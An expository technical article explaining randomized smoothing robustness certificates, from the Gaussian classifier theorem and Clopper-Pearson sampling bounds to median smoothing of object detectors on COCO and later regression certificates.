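# Randomized smoothing certificates for object detection and semantic segmentation

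## How adding noise and counting votes certifies a network's answer

Randomized smoothing is a technique for proving that small changes to an image cannot alter a neural network's classification of it. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common class. A short calculation on the vote count then gives a certified radius, and no change to the image smaller than that radius can overturn the majority. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the version of this result that most later work uses, for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Object detectors instead draw labelled boxes around objects such as vehicles and pedestrians, and semantic segmenters assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. The certificates for detectors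 and segmenters rest on the classifier theorem and add little to its mathematics.

### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make a network give a wrong answer. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, write the attacked image as x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the change. They measure δ by its ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues explain that a perturbation of norm 1.0 could change one pixel value in an 8-bit image by 255 grey levels, a hundred values by 25 levels each, or a thousand by 8 each. Modern classifiers without a defence are often close to 0% accurate against attacks of norm 0.5.

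Researchers first defended against adversarial attacks with heuristics, above all adversarial training, which mixes attacked images into the training data. Stronger attacks later broke many of these defences, since a failed attack is evidence only about that attack. A certificate is a proven statement that the output stays the same for every perturbation in a stated set, whatever method the attacker uses to find one. Such certificates are sound but not complete, in the terms of *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), meaning that a certified answer is stable but an uncertified one may be stable too.

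In 2019, other methods of computing certificates either worked through the network's layers one at a time or encoded the whole network as an optimization problem. Exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of roughly 100,000 activations, far too small for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing only requires running the network, so the proof holds regardless of the network's size or internal design.

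### What detectors and segmenters output

A detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score, and the length of the list varies from image to image. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes how detectors usually produce this list. Each of the network's output heads is responsible for one box, and there are many more heads than objects, so several boxes tend to land on the same object. As a last stage, a filter called non-maximum suppression removes the surplus. It discards every box whose score falls below a threshold, keeps the highest-scoring remaining box, and deletes the other boxes that overlap it heavily. It repeats the last two steps until every box has been kept or deleted.

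The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, for an IoU of 0.67. IoU is also used to score detectors, by comparing each predicted box with a human-drawn one. Some attacks on detectors corrupt the class label, and some lower the confidence of candidate boxes. In physical tests, printed patches and patterned clothing have hidden people from detectors.

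A segmenter's output has a fixed shape, with one class for each pixel. One run on a frame of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels therefore makes about 2.1 million classifications. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows a street scene where an attack with a small ℓ2 perturbation produces a map that looks very different from the true one.

Counting votes is straightforward when the answer is one label. It is harder for a detector, since one noisy copy may yield seven boxes and the next nine, in a different order. Chiang and colleagues instead treat box coordinates as numbers and take medians over the noisy runs. A segmenter allows a separate vote at every pixel, but this requires a very large number of simultaneous statistical tests, which the method of Fischer and colleagues is largely designed to handle. Both methods apply the theorem below to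 one coordinate or one pixel at a time.

### The smoothed network and its radius

Call the ordinary network f, the base network. Cohen and colleagues define a new predictor g, the smoothed network: g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return on x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each pixel value. Write p_A for the probability of that most likely class A, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. The theorem is that g returns A for every perturbed image x + δ whose perturbation has an ℓ2 norm below

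R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.976) is about 1.98 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09. The formula still holds if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B.

In practice, almost everyone uses a simpler form. The classes other than A have a total probability of 1 − p_A, so the runner-up's probability p_B is at most that. Replacing p_B with this bound gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is positive whenever p_A exceeds one half. The simpler form can give a smaller radius than the full formula. For example, with p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, it gives 0.25σ instead of 0.77σ. Cohen and colleagues found, however, that noisy votes that do not go to the top class usually go to a single rival, in which case the two forms nearly agree.

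The noise level σ multiplies the certified radius, but stronger noise also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers p_A and the accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed network with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of test images, and both right and certified at radius 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 1.00 it could certify out to radius 3.0, though only for 12% of images, and its plain accuracy dropped to 44%. A base network trained only on clean images classifies noisy ones poorly, so they trained theirs on images with the same noise added. Carlini and colleagues later raised the 49% to 71% using the same theorem, by placing a ready-made denoising network in front of a ready-made classifier to improve accuracy under noise.

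### Why the theorem holds

The noisy copies of x form a round Gaussian cloud centred on x, and for a fixed perturbation δ, the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. We know only that f assigns class A to at least a fraction p_A of the cloud around x. We need to find the smallest share of the shifted cloud that f could assign to class A.

The worst-case base network assigns class A to points that make up p_A of the original cloud and are as rare as possible in the shifted one. How rare a point z is in the shifted cloud relative to the original is measured by the ratio of the shifted cloud's density to the original's at z. For two Gaussians of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it increases in that direction. The worst network therefore assigns class A to the points furthest back, against δ, until they make up p_A of the original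 cloud. These points form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful way to test which of two distributions a sample came from, shows that no other region with the same share of the original cloud has a smaller share of the shifted one.

With the worst case in hand, the problem has one dimension. Along the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ, and the half-space holds a share p_A of it, so the boundary sits σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x. Moving the centre of the cloud by ‖δ‖ (the norm of δ) towards the boundary leaves class A with a share of

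Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The top class's minimum share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gives the short formula for R. The full formula also bounds the runner-up's share, using the same argument with a half-space on the opposite side. The runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and R is the distance at which this maximum equals the top class's minimum.

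The half-space is itself a possible base network, so improving the bound requires more information about f. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes it as the tightest certificate available from the vote probability alone. The bound can still greatly underestimate a given network's robustness. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero for it.

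### Estimating the vote

The theorem concerns true probabilities, and nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, sampling and confidence bounds are a separate step that has to come before anyone reports a radius. Cohen and colleagues do it in two stages:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (they used 100) and take the most frequent class as the candidate for A.
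2. Run f on a larger number n of new noisy copies and count the votes k for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the failure probability that the user has chosen in advance.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, that is, return no answer.

The second stage uses fresh noise because a class that did well in the first batch by chance would get an inflated vote count if the same batch were reused.

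The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. It is the value of p at which the probability of getting k or more votes out of n is exactly α. For any smaller p, that probability would be below α. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives the bound in closed form as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which is how software computes it.

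Suppose that σ = 0.25, n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, and that the network classifies 990 of the noisy copies as "car". The raw share is 0.990, but the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is about 0.976. Since Φ⁻¹(0.976) is about 1.98, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.98, or about 0.49. That would cover a change of 126 grey levels to one pixel value, or of about 4 levels to each of a thousand pixel values. Using the raw share would give a radius of 0.58, but without any guarantee. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the same share supports a radius of about 0.57, so most of the gap is due to the small sample. With 1,000 runs, the procedure abstains if the candidate has fewer than about 550 votes, because the bound is then no higher than one half.

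The vote share used in the certificate must be calculated over all noisy runs, which is easy to get wrong with detectors because they drop boxes with low scores. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) considers a system that discards nine out of ten noisy runs, with 90% of the remaining runs agreeing. The share among all runs is then 9%, and putting 90% into the formula may certify a radius that contains a change of answer. In a one-dimensional example from the paper with σ = 1, using the share among only the remaining runs gives a radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. The paper also reports confirmed changes of answer inside such false radii for a publicly released confidence filter. The same mistake for a detector would be to count how often a box is labelled "car" among only those runs in which a box appeared.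 Including the runs without a box in the total corrects the mistake and requires no extra runs.

### Why a unanimous vote still has a limited radius

If every noisy copy votes for "car", the formula might seem to promise an infinite radius, since Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. The confidence bound prevents this. A class with true probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so after a unanimous vote the lower bound is the p for which pⁿ = α, namely α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 this sets a ceiling that no image can exceed, however easy it is:

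| Noisy runs | Highest possible bound on p_A | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

Running the network a thousand times more often makes the maximum certifiable radius two and a half times as large. Cohen and colleagues say a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 runs, but the exact figure is nearer 220,000. Increasing the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than increasing the radius. With 1,000 runs, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum radius only from 2.46σ to about 2.2σ.

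This sampling is slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs per image, which took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card for ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set this way would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Later work often uses fewer runs, though Zargarbashi and colleagues still used 2,000 per image as their baseline in November 2026.

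Getting an answer from the smoothed network without a radius takes less computation. Cohen and colleagues' procedure for this compares the counts of the top two classes and abstains unless the lead is statistically clear. With 100 runs it took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of ImageNet; with 1,000 runs it abstained on 4%. The certificate does not prevent an attacker from causing abstentions. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to push p_A down to barely more than one half. The smoothed network's answer is then still A, as the theorem guarantees, but the lead is too small to detect from a sample of noisy runs, so the procedure abstains and a car might well get no label.

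### What the 99.9% refers to

The probability α applies only to the sampled noise, not to the attacker's choice of perturbation. A certificate, if correct, covers every perturbation within the certified radius, including one designed by an attacker with full knowledge of the network's weights. A confidence of 99.9% means that, on a given image, the sampled noise has at most a one in a thousand chance of producing a false certificate, not that 99.9% of perturbations are harmless. An operator who certifies 10,000 frames at this setting should allow for up to about ten false certificates on average, with no marker on the ones that are false.

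This reasoning assumes, as Zargarbashi and colleagues state, that the attacker may know the model and the clean image but not the random noise, which the system draws afresh for each query.

Their own method gives a different kind of probabilistic guarantee. They replace the certificate, which takes many runs of the network, with a test that takes one run, after choosing a threshold on a set of sample images. On average over images, at most a fraction α of future inputs will pass the test even though an attacker has changed their label, but there is no guarantee for any particular input. In their ImageNet experiment at radius 0.14, with α = 0.05, the test approved 56% of images, while ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs certified 70%. Their α applies to the stream of images as a whole, which is a weaker guarantee than that of Cohen and colleagues, whose α applies to each image separately.

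The certificate is also about g, the smoothed network, and not about f. If a car runs the base network once per frame on the clean camera image, the certificate gives that output no protection, even if the two networks agree on that frame. The base network is exactly as easy to fool as it was before. To use the guarantee, the system has to act on the majority vote, and so it has to do the noisy runs while driving. (Some methods sample in order to make statements about the original network, but their guarantees are of another type.)

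A certificate does not show that the answer is right. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input, which makes it certified on every image but useless. The paper also argues that certificates cannot show whether an image has been attacked, since an attacked image can receive one too. That is correct, but because distance is symmetric, if the attacker's perturbation is smaller than the radius certified on the image the camera delivers, the smoothed network would have given the same answer on the untouched image. Checking whether that answer is right takes ordinary testing, which is why published results count only images that are both correct and certified.

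### The limit for other norms

Much of the literature on attacks measures perturbations by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 grey levels may change every value in the image by up to 8. Smoothing can certify very little against this attacker when images are large. If all d pixel values shift by e, the ℓ2 norm of the change is e√d, so a certificate with ℓ2 radius R covers an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d. A colour frame of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels has about 6.3 million values, so √d is about 2,508. On that frame, the radius of 0.49 from the example covers about 0.05 of a grey level, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Covering 8 levels would take an ℓ2 radius of about 79, which requires a σ of 32 with 1,000 unanimous runs, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart.

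Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms, but three papers from 2020 largely ruled this out for ℓ∞. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise giving ℓ∞ robustness to every possible base classifier must have a variance that grows in proportion to d, the number of pixel values, on at least 99% of those values. They conclude that dividing the Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost the best one can do. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that when noise is drawn independently for each pixel value, the largest certifiable ℓp radius falls as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) for p above 2, which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes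 and Sizes*, proved the most general result, that the 1/√d limit applies to every method that uses only the vote probability, even if the noise distribution varies from image to image.

Higher resolution helps somewhat, because a large image stays recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging each block of four neighbouring pixels halves the noise, so when the sides of an image double, σ can double without hiding more of the content that survives averaging. The ℓ2 radius then doubles along with √d, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which requires the smoothed network to be able to tell apart any two images at a fixed ℓ∞ distance, including two that differ in a single pixel. Losing such fine detail is harmless for a truck that fills half the frame, but less so for a pedestrian a dozen pixels tall. Another way past the barrier, which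 Yang and colleagues mention, is to collect more information about the base network than its vote share. An algorithm that Dvijotham and others published in 2019 does this, but it runs about 100 times slower than the methods that only count votes.

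## Bounding boxes: median smoothing of YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN

Chiang and colleagues produced the first certificate for object detectors by taking the median of each box edge over 2,000 noisy runs. The user chooses a radius R in advance, and the certificate gives lower and upper limits for every edge of every box that hold for all perturbations with an ℓ2 norm below R.

Median smoothing was applied to three existing detectors without retraining them. YOLOv3 predicts all its boxes in one pass over the image. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an extra output that outlines each object.

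### Why averaging fails for box edges

Voting is already a kind of averaging. If each noisy run scores 1 for returning class A and 0 otherwise, the average score is p_A. The same theorem extends to any output with known limits l and u. Let m be the position of the average within that range, so that m = (average − l)/(u − l). After any perturbation smaller than R, the average lies between

l + (u − l)Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − R/σ) and l + (u − l)Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + R/σ).

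The bound is loose because the formula uses the whole output range and the average, but not how closely the noisy runs agree. If every noisy run on a 640-pixel-wide image puts the left edge of a car within a pixel of column 320, the formula with σ = 0.25 and R = 0.36 still allows the average to move anywhere from column 48 to column 592. For an edge at column 40 the interval is 1 to 296, which is narrower but still too wide to be useful. Chiang and colleagues point out that the guarantee is therefore weakest for objects in the middle of the image.

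Outliers also shift the average. If 5% of the runs put the left edge at column 600 and the rest put it at column 100, the average is 125 and the median is still 100. When some noisy runs place a box on one object and the rest place it on another, the average box lies between the two objects and may fit neither.

### The median and its guarantee

Write h_p(x) for the p-th percentile of a box edge, the value that the detector's output on noisy copies of x stays at or below with probability p. The smoothed edge is the median, h_0.5(x). The lemma of Chiang and colleagues is that for every perturbation δ with a norm below R,

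h_a(x) ≤ h_0.5(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), where a = Φ(−R/σ) and b = Φ(R/σ).

So the median on the attacked image lies between two percentiles of the outputs on the unattacked image, and anyone can estimate those by sampling. (For a percentile p other than the median, the two limits are Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) ± R/σ).)

The proof treats the edge as a two-class problem and reuses the classifier theorem. Let T = h_b(x) be the upper limit, and label each noisy run "yes" if its output is at most T. On noisy copies of x, the label is "yes" with probability at least b. The detector with this labeling is a two-class classifier, so under a perturbation δ the probability of "yes" is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − ‖δ‖/σ). Since Φ⁻¹(b) = R/σ by the definition of b, and ‖δ‖ < R, this probability is above one half. More than half of the outputs on noisy copies of the attacked image are therefore at most T, and so is their median. The same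 argument, with "yes" meaning that the output is at least h_a(x), gives the lower limit.

With the median, the width of the interval depends on how much the predictions vary between runs. If an edge's position under noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s pixels, the attacked median stays within s × R/σ pixels of the original one. The car edge that every run puts within a pixel of column 320 gets an interval at most two pixels wide, compared with 544 pixels for averaging. Median smoothing also doesn't require knowing the output range, which may be infinite.

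### Reading the limits off 2,000 sorted outputs

Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and R = 0.36. A perturbation of size R could change one pixel value by 92 grey levels or a thousand values by about 3 levels each. Spread evenly over a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, it would change each value by about a tenth of a grey level.

With these settings R/σ is 1.44, so the two percentiles are Φ(−1.44), or about 7.5%, and Φ(1.44), or about 92.5%. Among the 2,000 outputs for one edge, sorted from smallest to largest, these percentiles should be near the 150th and 1,850th values. Those values are only estimates of the true percentiles, so the procedure moves outwards to allow for sampling error. The number of outputs below the true 92.5th percentile follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 1,850 and a standard deviation of about 12. Chiang and colleagues wanted each limit to hold with 99.999%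 confidence, which requires moving a little over four standard deviations, or roughly 50 ranks. The limits are therefore the values at about ranks 100 and 1,900.

In practice, the certificate for an edge is the range covered by the middle 90% of the noisy runs. This calculation requires no assumptions about how the outputs are distributed.

The number of runs limits the radius, as it does with a unanimous vote. With 2,000 runs and the same σ and confidence, the two ranks fall outside the list once the radius exceeds about 0.63, so no edge has a finite limit on both sides.

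### Turning a list of boxes into a fixed set of numbers

The lemma applies to one number at a time, and that number must describe the same thing in every run. In a detector's raw list, the left edge of the third box may belong to a bus in one run and to a bicycle in the next. Chiang and colleagues add a step that converts every list into a vector with fixed slots, each holding the four edges of a box and its label. They smooth the detector, its suppression filter and this step together as one function.

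The step has three parts:

1. Divide the boxes into bins, by label, by location, or by both. For location, they cut the image into a grid of three by three cells and assign each box to the cell that contains its centre.
2. Sort the boxes within each bin, either by confidence score or by the position of the centre.
3. Fill the unused slots with infinity, so that every slot has a value in every run.

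Empty slots are padded with infinity, which sorts last, so the same percentiles also show whether a box exists. If a slot is empty in more than about 5% of the runs, the value at rank 1,900 is infinite and the certificate does not rule out the box disappearing. If the slot is empty in more than half of the runs, the smoothed detector returns no box there.

One box that is detected unreliably can spoil the certificates of the boxes sorted after it. Suppose a bin holds three cars, each 100 pixels wide, with left edges at columns 50, 200 and 400, and noise hides the first one in 20% of the runs. In those runs the other two cars move up one slot. Across all runs, the first slot therefore contains 50 in 80% of the runs and 200 in the rest, the second contains 200 or 400, and the third contains 400 or infinity. All three medians are correct, but the upper limits are 200, 400 and infinity, so none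 of the cars gets a usable certificate, although the detector found two of them every time. Binning limits this effect, because a dog that appears in half of the runs cannot displace a car in another bin. With location bins, however, a box whose centre lies near a grid line may land in different cells in different runs.

The label is the fifth number in each slot. It counts as certified only if its lower and upper limits are the same class, so about 95% of the runs have to agree. Class numbers have no natural order, so the median could be a class that few runs chose. If car, bus and truck are numbered in that order and the runs split between them, the median could be "bus" with only a few votes. Such a label is never certified, but the smoothed detector would still output it.

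The smoothed box may likewise be one that no run of the detector returned. Chiang and colleagues note that a median is always a value the detector produced. That is true of each edge separately, but the four medians may come from different runs.

### From edge limits to certified average precision

Each box now has an interval for each of its four edges. Chiang and colleagues test the worst case by finding the box within those intervals that has the lowest IoU with the human-drawn one. If the intervals allow the left edge to pass the right one, the lowest IoU is zero. Otherwise they check the 16 boxes with every edge at one end of its interval. These are enough because moving one edge raises the IoU until that edge meets the true one and lowers it afterwards, so the minimum over an interval is at one of its ends. The box is certifiably correct if the lowest IoU is above 0.5 and the label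 is certified and right.

Suppose a predicted box exactly matches a true box 100 pixels square. If each edge can move up to 10 pixels either way, the worst IoU is 0.64, which occurs when all four edges move inwards. At 15 pixels, the worst IoU is 0.49, so the box fails the 0.5 threshold. The tolerance is just under 15% of the side length, so the edges of a 20-pixel square can move by less than 3 pixels.

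Certified recall is the number of certifiably correct boxes divided by the number of labelled objects in the test set. Certified precision divides the same number by the maximum number of boxes that the smoothed detector could output under attack, which is found by counting slots. Chiang and colleagues describe the counted slots as "certifiably non-empty", but the maximum must include every slot that an attacker might fill. Their remark that the count rises with the radius is consistent only with this second reading.

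Average precision (AP), the standard metric for detectors, is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the score threshold for keeping a box varies. Changing the threshold changes which boxes enter the slots, so each threshold defines a new function to smooth. Chiang and colleagues evaluated five thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8 and added up the area under the resulting steps, so their smoothed and certified AP figures are both lower bounds on the true area.

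### Results on 5,000 COCO images

The experiments used MS-COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. The detectors had not been trained on noisy images, so each noisy copy first went through DnCNN, an existing denoising network.

| Detector | AP before smoothing | AP after smoothing | Certified AP at R = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
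| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Smoothing lowers YOLOv3's AP by about a third even without an attack, and its certified AP is about an eighth of the smoothed AP. The two R-CNN detectors have slightly higher AP than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but well under half its certified AP. Chiang and colleagues call this surprising but do not explain it.

The figure of 4.2% does not mean that the method certifies 4.2% of objects. The detailed results for YOLOv3 show two separate losses:

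| Score threshold | Recall, smoothed | Certified recall | Boxes output per 100 objects | Most boxes possible under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.9% | 11.4% | 23 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 29.2% | 14.4% | 36 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 14.7% | 63 | 145 |

The last two columns come from dividing recall by precision. At the strictest threshold, more than half of the objects that the smoothed detector finds are certifiably correct. At lower thresholds it finds more objects, but hardly any more that are certifiable. Lowering the threshold also adds many slots that an attacker might fill with false boxes, and certified precision drops from 30% to 10%. The area under such a curve is bound to be small. Certified recall is probably the more useful number for a car, but it is only 11% to 15%, so the certificate guarantees nothing useful about at least 85% of labelled objects.

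Both the binning and the denoiser matter a great deal. With boxes sorted by location, YOLOv3 scored as follows:

| Bins | AP with denoiser | Certified AP with denoiser | AP without denoiser | Certified AP without denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| By label | 29.8% | 3.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| By location | 28.9% | 2.7% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| By both | 32.0% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

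Without the denoiser the smoothed detector barely works, because YOLOv3 cannot detect objects reliably in images with this much noise. Using both kinds of bin more than triples the certified AP over using none. The detector and the noise are the same in every row, so this gain comes entirely from the binning. Sorting by location usually beat sorting by confidence score, presumably because scores fluctuate from run to run, which moves boxes between slots. The exception was the certified AP with location bins alone, where sorting by score gave 3.2% and sorting by location gave 2.7%.

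Chiang and colleagues also varied the radius, keeping the threshold at 0.8 and using only the first 500 images. Certified recall was 13.5% at radius 0.10, 10.8% at 0.25, 9.1% at 0.36 and 6.8% at 0.50, compared with 16.1% with no attacker. Certified precision fell much faster, from 63% to 16%. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer warned that the first 500 images might not represent the whole set. The results support this, since the same detector had a recall of 20.9% on all 5,000 images, so the figures by radius are best read as a trend.

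### How loose the bound is

Another reviewer asked how the detector would perform against a powerful attack, ideally one tailored to the defence. The published paper includes one such test, in which Chiang and colleagues ran Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack on the classification stage of detectors, against their best smoothed YOLOv3 within the certified radius. The attack lowered recall by only 1.1%. The certificate allows a fall of 9 to 23 percentage points, depending on the threshold, and they concluded that the bound is probably quite loose.

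The attack was too weak to support much of a conclusion. It took 20 steps and estimated the gradient, the direction in which to change the image, from 5 noisy copies at each step. This took 100 runs of the detector in total, a twentieth of the number the defence uses for a single prediction. An average over 5 copies still has 45% of the random variation of a single copy, so the gradient estimates were very noisy. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) ran the DAG attack for 100 steps against detectors without random noise, which are easier targets because the gradient is exact. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, DAG cut an ordinary detector's mean AP on KITTI, a set of driving images, from 79.8% to 20.9%. Chiang and colleagues don't report running their attack on the unsmoothed YOLOv3 at 0.36, so we can't tell how much of the 1.1% reflects the defence and how much the attack.

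The choice of attack can greatly change such an estimate, as research on classifiers shows. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked smoothed classifiers and measured how far beyond the certified radius the smallest successful perturbation lay. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, their own attack, which uses the certificates to choose its step sizes, needed a median of 127% more than the certified radius. A standard gradient attack needed 211% more, and two others needed 654% and 4,747% more. Judged by the last attack alone, the bound would seem loose by a factor of almost 50, but the best attack puts the factor at 2.3. Even 2.3 is an upper estimate, since a better attack might find smaller perturbations, and it covers only the 63% of images on which their attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, which has smaller images, the best attack came within 56% of the certified radius.

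Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, found that the smoothing settings that give classifiers high certified robustness are very different from those that defeat actual black-box attacks while keeping the classifier accurate. A detector's certified AP, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to its performance under attack.

Chiang and colleagues were still probably right that their certificate is loose. Their calculation assumes that one perturbation can push all four edges of every box in the image to their worst values and also fill every slot that could be filled. A single direction in image space could do all of this to a specially constructed detector, but probably not to a real one. Neither the 16-corner check nor the count of possible boxes accounts for conflicts between the attacker's aims. The DAG experiment cannot show how loose the certificate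 is. The smoothed detector's true AP under the worst perturbation of size 0.36 lies between 4.2% and about 32%, and an attack of 100 runs hardly narrows that range. A fair test would need far more noisy copies per step and an attack aimed directly at the median of each edge.

### What 99.999% per limit leaves for a whole image

The 99.999% confidence applies to each limit separately. A box has five numbers with two limits each, so its certificate needs ten limits to hold together, and each may fail with a probability of one in 100,000. Adding up these failure probabilities (the union bound) shows that the certificate for one box holds with at least 99.99% confidence. For an image with ten boxes, the confidence is at least 99.9%. Over the 5,000 test images, at ten boxes each, up to about five of the half a million limits would be false on average, too few to affect the reported AP.

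Strictly, the empty slots count too, because certified precision relies on an attacker being unable to fill them. With 80 labels and nine grid cells there are 720 bins, so even one slot per bin makes 7,200 limits, and the union bound then guarantees only 92.8% confidence. The real confidence is much closer to 99.9%, because an empty slot can only produce a false limit if a fair share of the noisy runs would fill it, and the chance that such a slot stays empty in all 2,000 runs is negligible.

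Chiang and colleagues could have restored 99.999% confidence for the whole image with only a small effect on their results. Each limit would have to move outwards by about 10 more ranks if there were a hundred limits, and by fewer than 20 if there were 7,200.

The published certificates are slightly too narrow for the detector that would actually run. The lemma bounds the true median on the attacked image, but the detector outputs the median of 2,000 samples, which may differ from it. The classifier procedure of Cohen and colleagues handles the corresponding problem by abstaining when the top class's lead is unclear, while the detection procedure returns the sample median without any check. At the same confidence level, the sample median could lie anywhere between the true 45th and 55th percentiles. Applying the lemma to those percentiles corrects for this and moves the upper limit from about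 rank 1,900 to about rank 1,925.

### Regression certificates since 2020

Later work has used the median lemma mostly outside detection. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) applies it to networks that score image quality, also with 2,000 noisy copies. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses it to certify a network that picks the noise level for each image, and *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) covers this kind of smoothing for watermarks. *COMMIT* (2024) takes medians of 3D box parameters.

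The main theoretical advance came in July 2026, when Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, went back to averaging and removed its dependence on the output range. They measure the variance C of the noisy outputs and show that the average stays within a tolerance t for every perturbation smaller than

σ√(log(1 + t²/C)).

They then add the length G of the smoothed function's gradient, that is, how steeply the average changes around the image. The largest possible shift at distance r becomes

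rG + √(C − σ²G²) × √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²).

The first term is the shift that would occur if the function were linear. The second accounts for any additional shift that the measured variance allows. Numerical optimization tightens the bound further for outputs with known limits.

They tested it on tasks whose output is a single number. For predicting the rotation of handwritten digits to within 10 degrees, the mean certified radius was 0.210, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing, an earlier method that discards the most extreme outputs before averaging. For estimating a person's age from a photograph to within 6 years, the mean radii were 2.15 and 0.82. Both tests used 100 images and a confidence of only 90%. They also attacked 100 of the digit images. The successful perturbations were on average 3.4 times as large as the certified radius, excluding 18 images on which the attack reached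 its search limit.

Two of the 100 attacks succeeded inside the certified radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to estimation error, which their confidence level allows for. They acknowledge that their confidence intervals are only approximately valid for any finite number of samples. The ranks in median smoothing have an exact binomial guarantee, so the approximation is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to present a certificate as proof.

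The method was not designed for detection. One reason to doubt that it would help there is that it was not compared with median smoothing, which seems hard to beat at the noise level and radius used for COCO. If an edge's position under noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s, median smoothing limits the shift to 1.44s, while the variance formula gives a limit of 2.64s. Adding the gradient lowers this limit to 1.44s only if the detector responds exactly linearly to noise.

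Outliers are the second reason to use the median limits instead of the variance formula. Suppose that in 4% of the runs a missing box shifts a slot's left edge by 150 pixels, while the other runs agree exactly. Those 4% fall outside the middle 90%, so they don't affect the median limits, and the edge is certified not to move at all. The variance formula certifies only that it moves by at most 78 pixels. An empty slot filled with infinity also makes the variance infinite, so using the formula would require rethinking the reduction from lists to slots.

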